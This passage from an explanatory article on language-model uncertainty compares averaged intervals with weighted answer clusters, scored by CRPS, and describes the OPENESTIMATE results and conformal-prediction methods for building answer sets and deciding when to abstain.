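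The gain depends little on the formula used to calculate confidence from the samples. With four other formulas, the trained models did better than both alternatives in 23 of 24 comparisons. But the evidence covers only short factual answers. The method also changes what the smaller clusters mean, because if training scatters wrong answers on purpose, the second most common answer may no longer be the model's next best guess.

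### Why an average with an interval fails for two clusters

Researchers often report numerical answers as an average and a symmetric interval, which works poorly when the answers form two clusters. The ten estimates of the number of seats in a theatre, five near 1,000 and five near 2,000, have an average of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 519. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 1,129 to 1,871 and contains none of the estimates. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation puts 53% of its probability between 1,100 and 1,850, a range that also contains no estimates.

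More samples narrow the interval but keep it centred near 1,500. As with the two answers to 47 × 86, the system would become more precise about a number that the model doesn't give.

The alternative is to report both clusters with their weights. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) provides a way to compare such reports. If F(x) is the reported probability that the quantity is at most x, the score is the area under (F(x) − I(x))², where I(x) is 0 below the true value and 1 at or above it. Lower scores are better, and when the report is a single number, the score is that number's distance from the true value.

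| Report | Score if the truth is 1,000 or 2,000 | Score if the truth is 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 500 | 0 |
| Normal distribution, mean 1,500 and standard deviation 500 | 301 | 117 |
| 1,000 or 2,000, each with a probability of 50% | 250 | 250 |

Giving separate answers, each with a weight, scores best if one of the clusters is right, but an average scores better if the clusters are errors on opposite sides of the truth. The choice therefore depends on why the clusters formed. A question with two readings needs two answers, but an average may be justified when the clusters come from two rough methods that err in opposite directions.

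In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas used this score to test six models on 178 quantities from health surveys, company finance and job listings, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers chose conditions like these at random so that the figures were unlikely to appear in the training text. The models had to state a probability distribution for each quantity.

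The baseline was an estimate from five records drawn at random from the actual data. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model and one of the best in the test, did no better than this baseline. Its CRPS, an error score, was 1.01 times the baseline's on company finance, 1.17 times on health and 2.42 times on salaries. All the models tended to overestimate, since more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their stated distributions. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

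The models always chose a normal, log-normal or beta distribution. The first two have a single peak, and a beta distribution can have two peaks only at the ends of its range. None of these distributions could represent clusters at 1,000 and 2,000 seats, so the test can't show whether the models' repeated estimates would have formed separate clusters.

### Answer sets with a guarantee

Weights are useful only if they are close to the real probabilities. Conformal prediction avoids this requirement by reporting a set of answers and using questions with known answers to decide how large it must be. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, applies it to answer clusters. Without his adjustments for uncertainty, the procedure is:

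1. For each calibration question, order the clusters from largest to smallest and add up the shares of those ahead of the correct answer. This is the question's score, which is 0 if the correct answer leads. If no response gave the correct answer, the score is 1.
2. Choose a threshold that covers the required share of the scores. For a 90% target and 100 calibration questions, this is the 91st smallest score.
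3. For a new question, include every cluster for which the shares ahead of it add up to no more than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.6 and answer shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the set contains the first two answers. The combined shares of the answers ahead of each one are 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and only the first two are below the threshold. In the AIME example, the two wrong answers ahead of 39 have 69% of the responses, so the set would include 39, the correct answer, only with a threshold of at least 0.69.

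If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, such a set should contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if an answer's share reflects only how often the model uses a certain method or makes a certain slip, because the calibration questions show how far down the list the correct answer tends to be. But the 90% is again an average over all questions, so coverage could be 99% on calculations and 81% on altered riddles.

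The set also can't contain an answer the model never gave. Azizi used 50 responses per question, ten to each of five versions of the question that the model wrote, so the clusters didn't come from one fixed prompt. With a target of 90%, Qwen3-8B's sets contained the correct answer on 81% of the TriviaQA questions and 37% of the SimpleQA questions. These were exactly the shares of questions on which at least one response matched the correct answer, so larger sets could not have helped.

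Azizi therefore trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the correct answer would appear among the responses. Over 78 evaluations with different models, question sets and random splits, average coverage was 74% on the questions it selected and 65% overall. The classifier makes failures easier to anticipate, but coverage is still below the target. For the theatre, the same approach could report two ranges, 980 to 1,050 and 1,900 to 2,100, instead of one range with an empty middle, but the experiments tested only short factual answers, not numerical estimates.

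A system can also use calibration questions to decide when not to answer. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) presents a method meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. In the paper's invented example, nine of ten responses name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one correctly names Canberra. The semantic entropy, rescaled to a 0–1 scale, is 0.55, which is below the threshold of 0.58, so the system would answer Sydney.

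The method raises the uncertainty, u, when a cluster looks unreliable, for example because its responses differ in meaning. It multiplies the odds, u/(1 − u), by a factor of at least 1. In the example, a factor of about 1.3 raises the uncertainty from 0.55 to 0.62, and the system declines to answer. If all ten responses had named Sydney, the uncertainty would have been zero, and no factor could have raised it.
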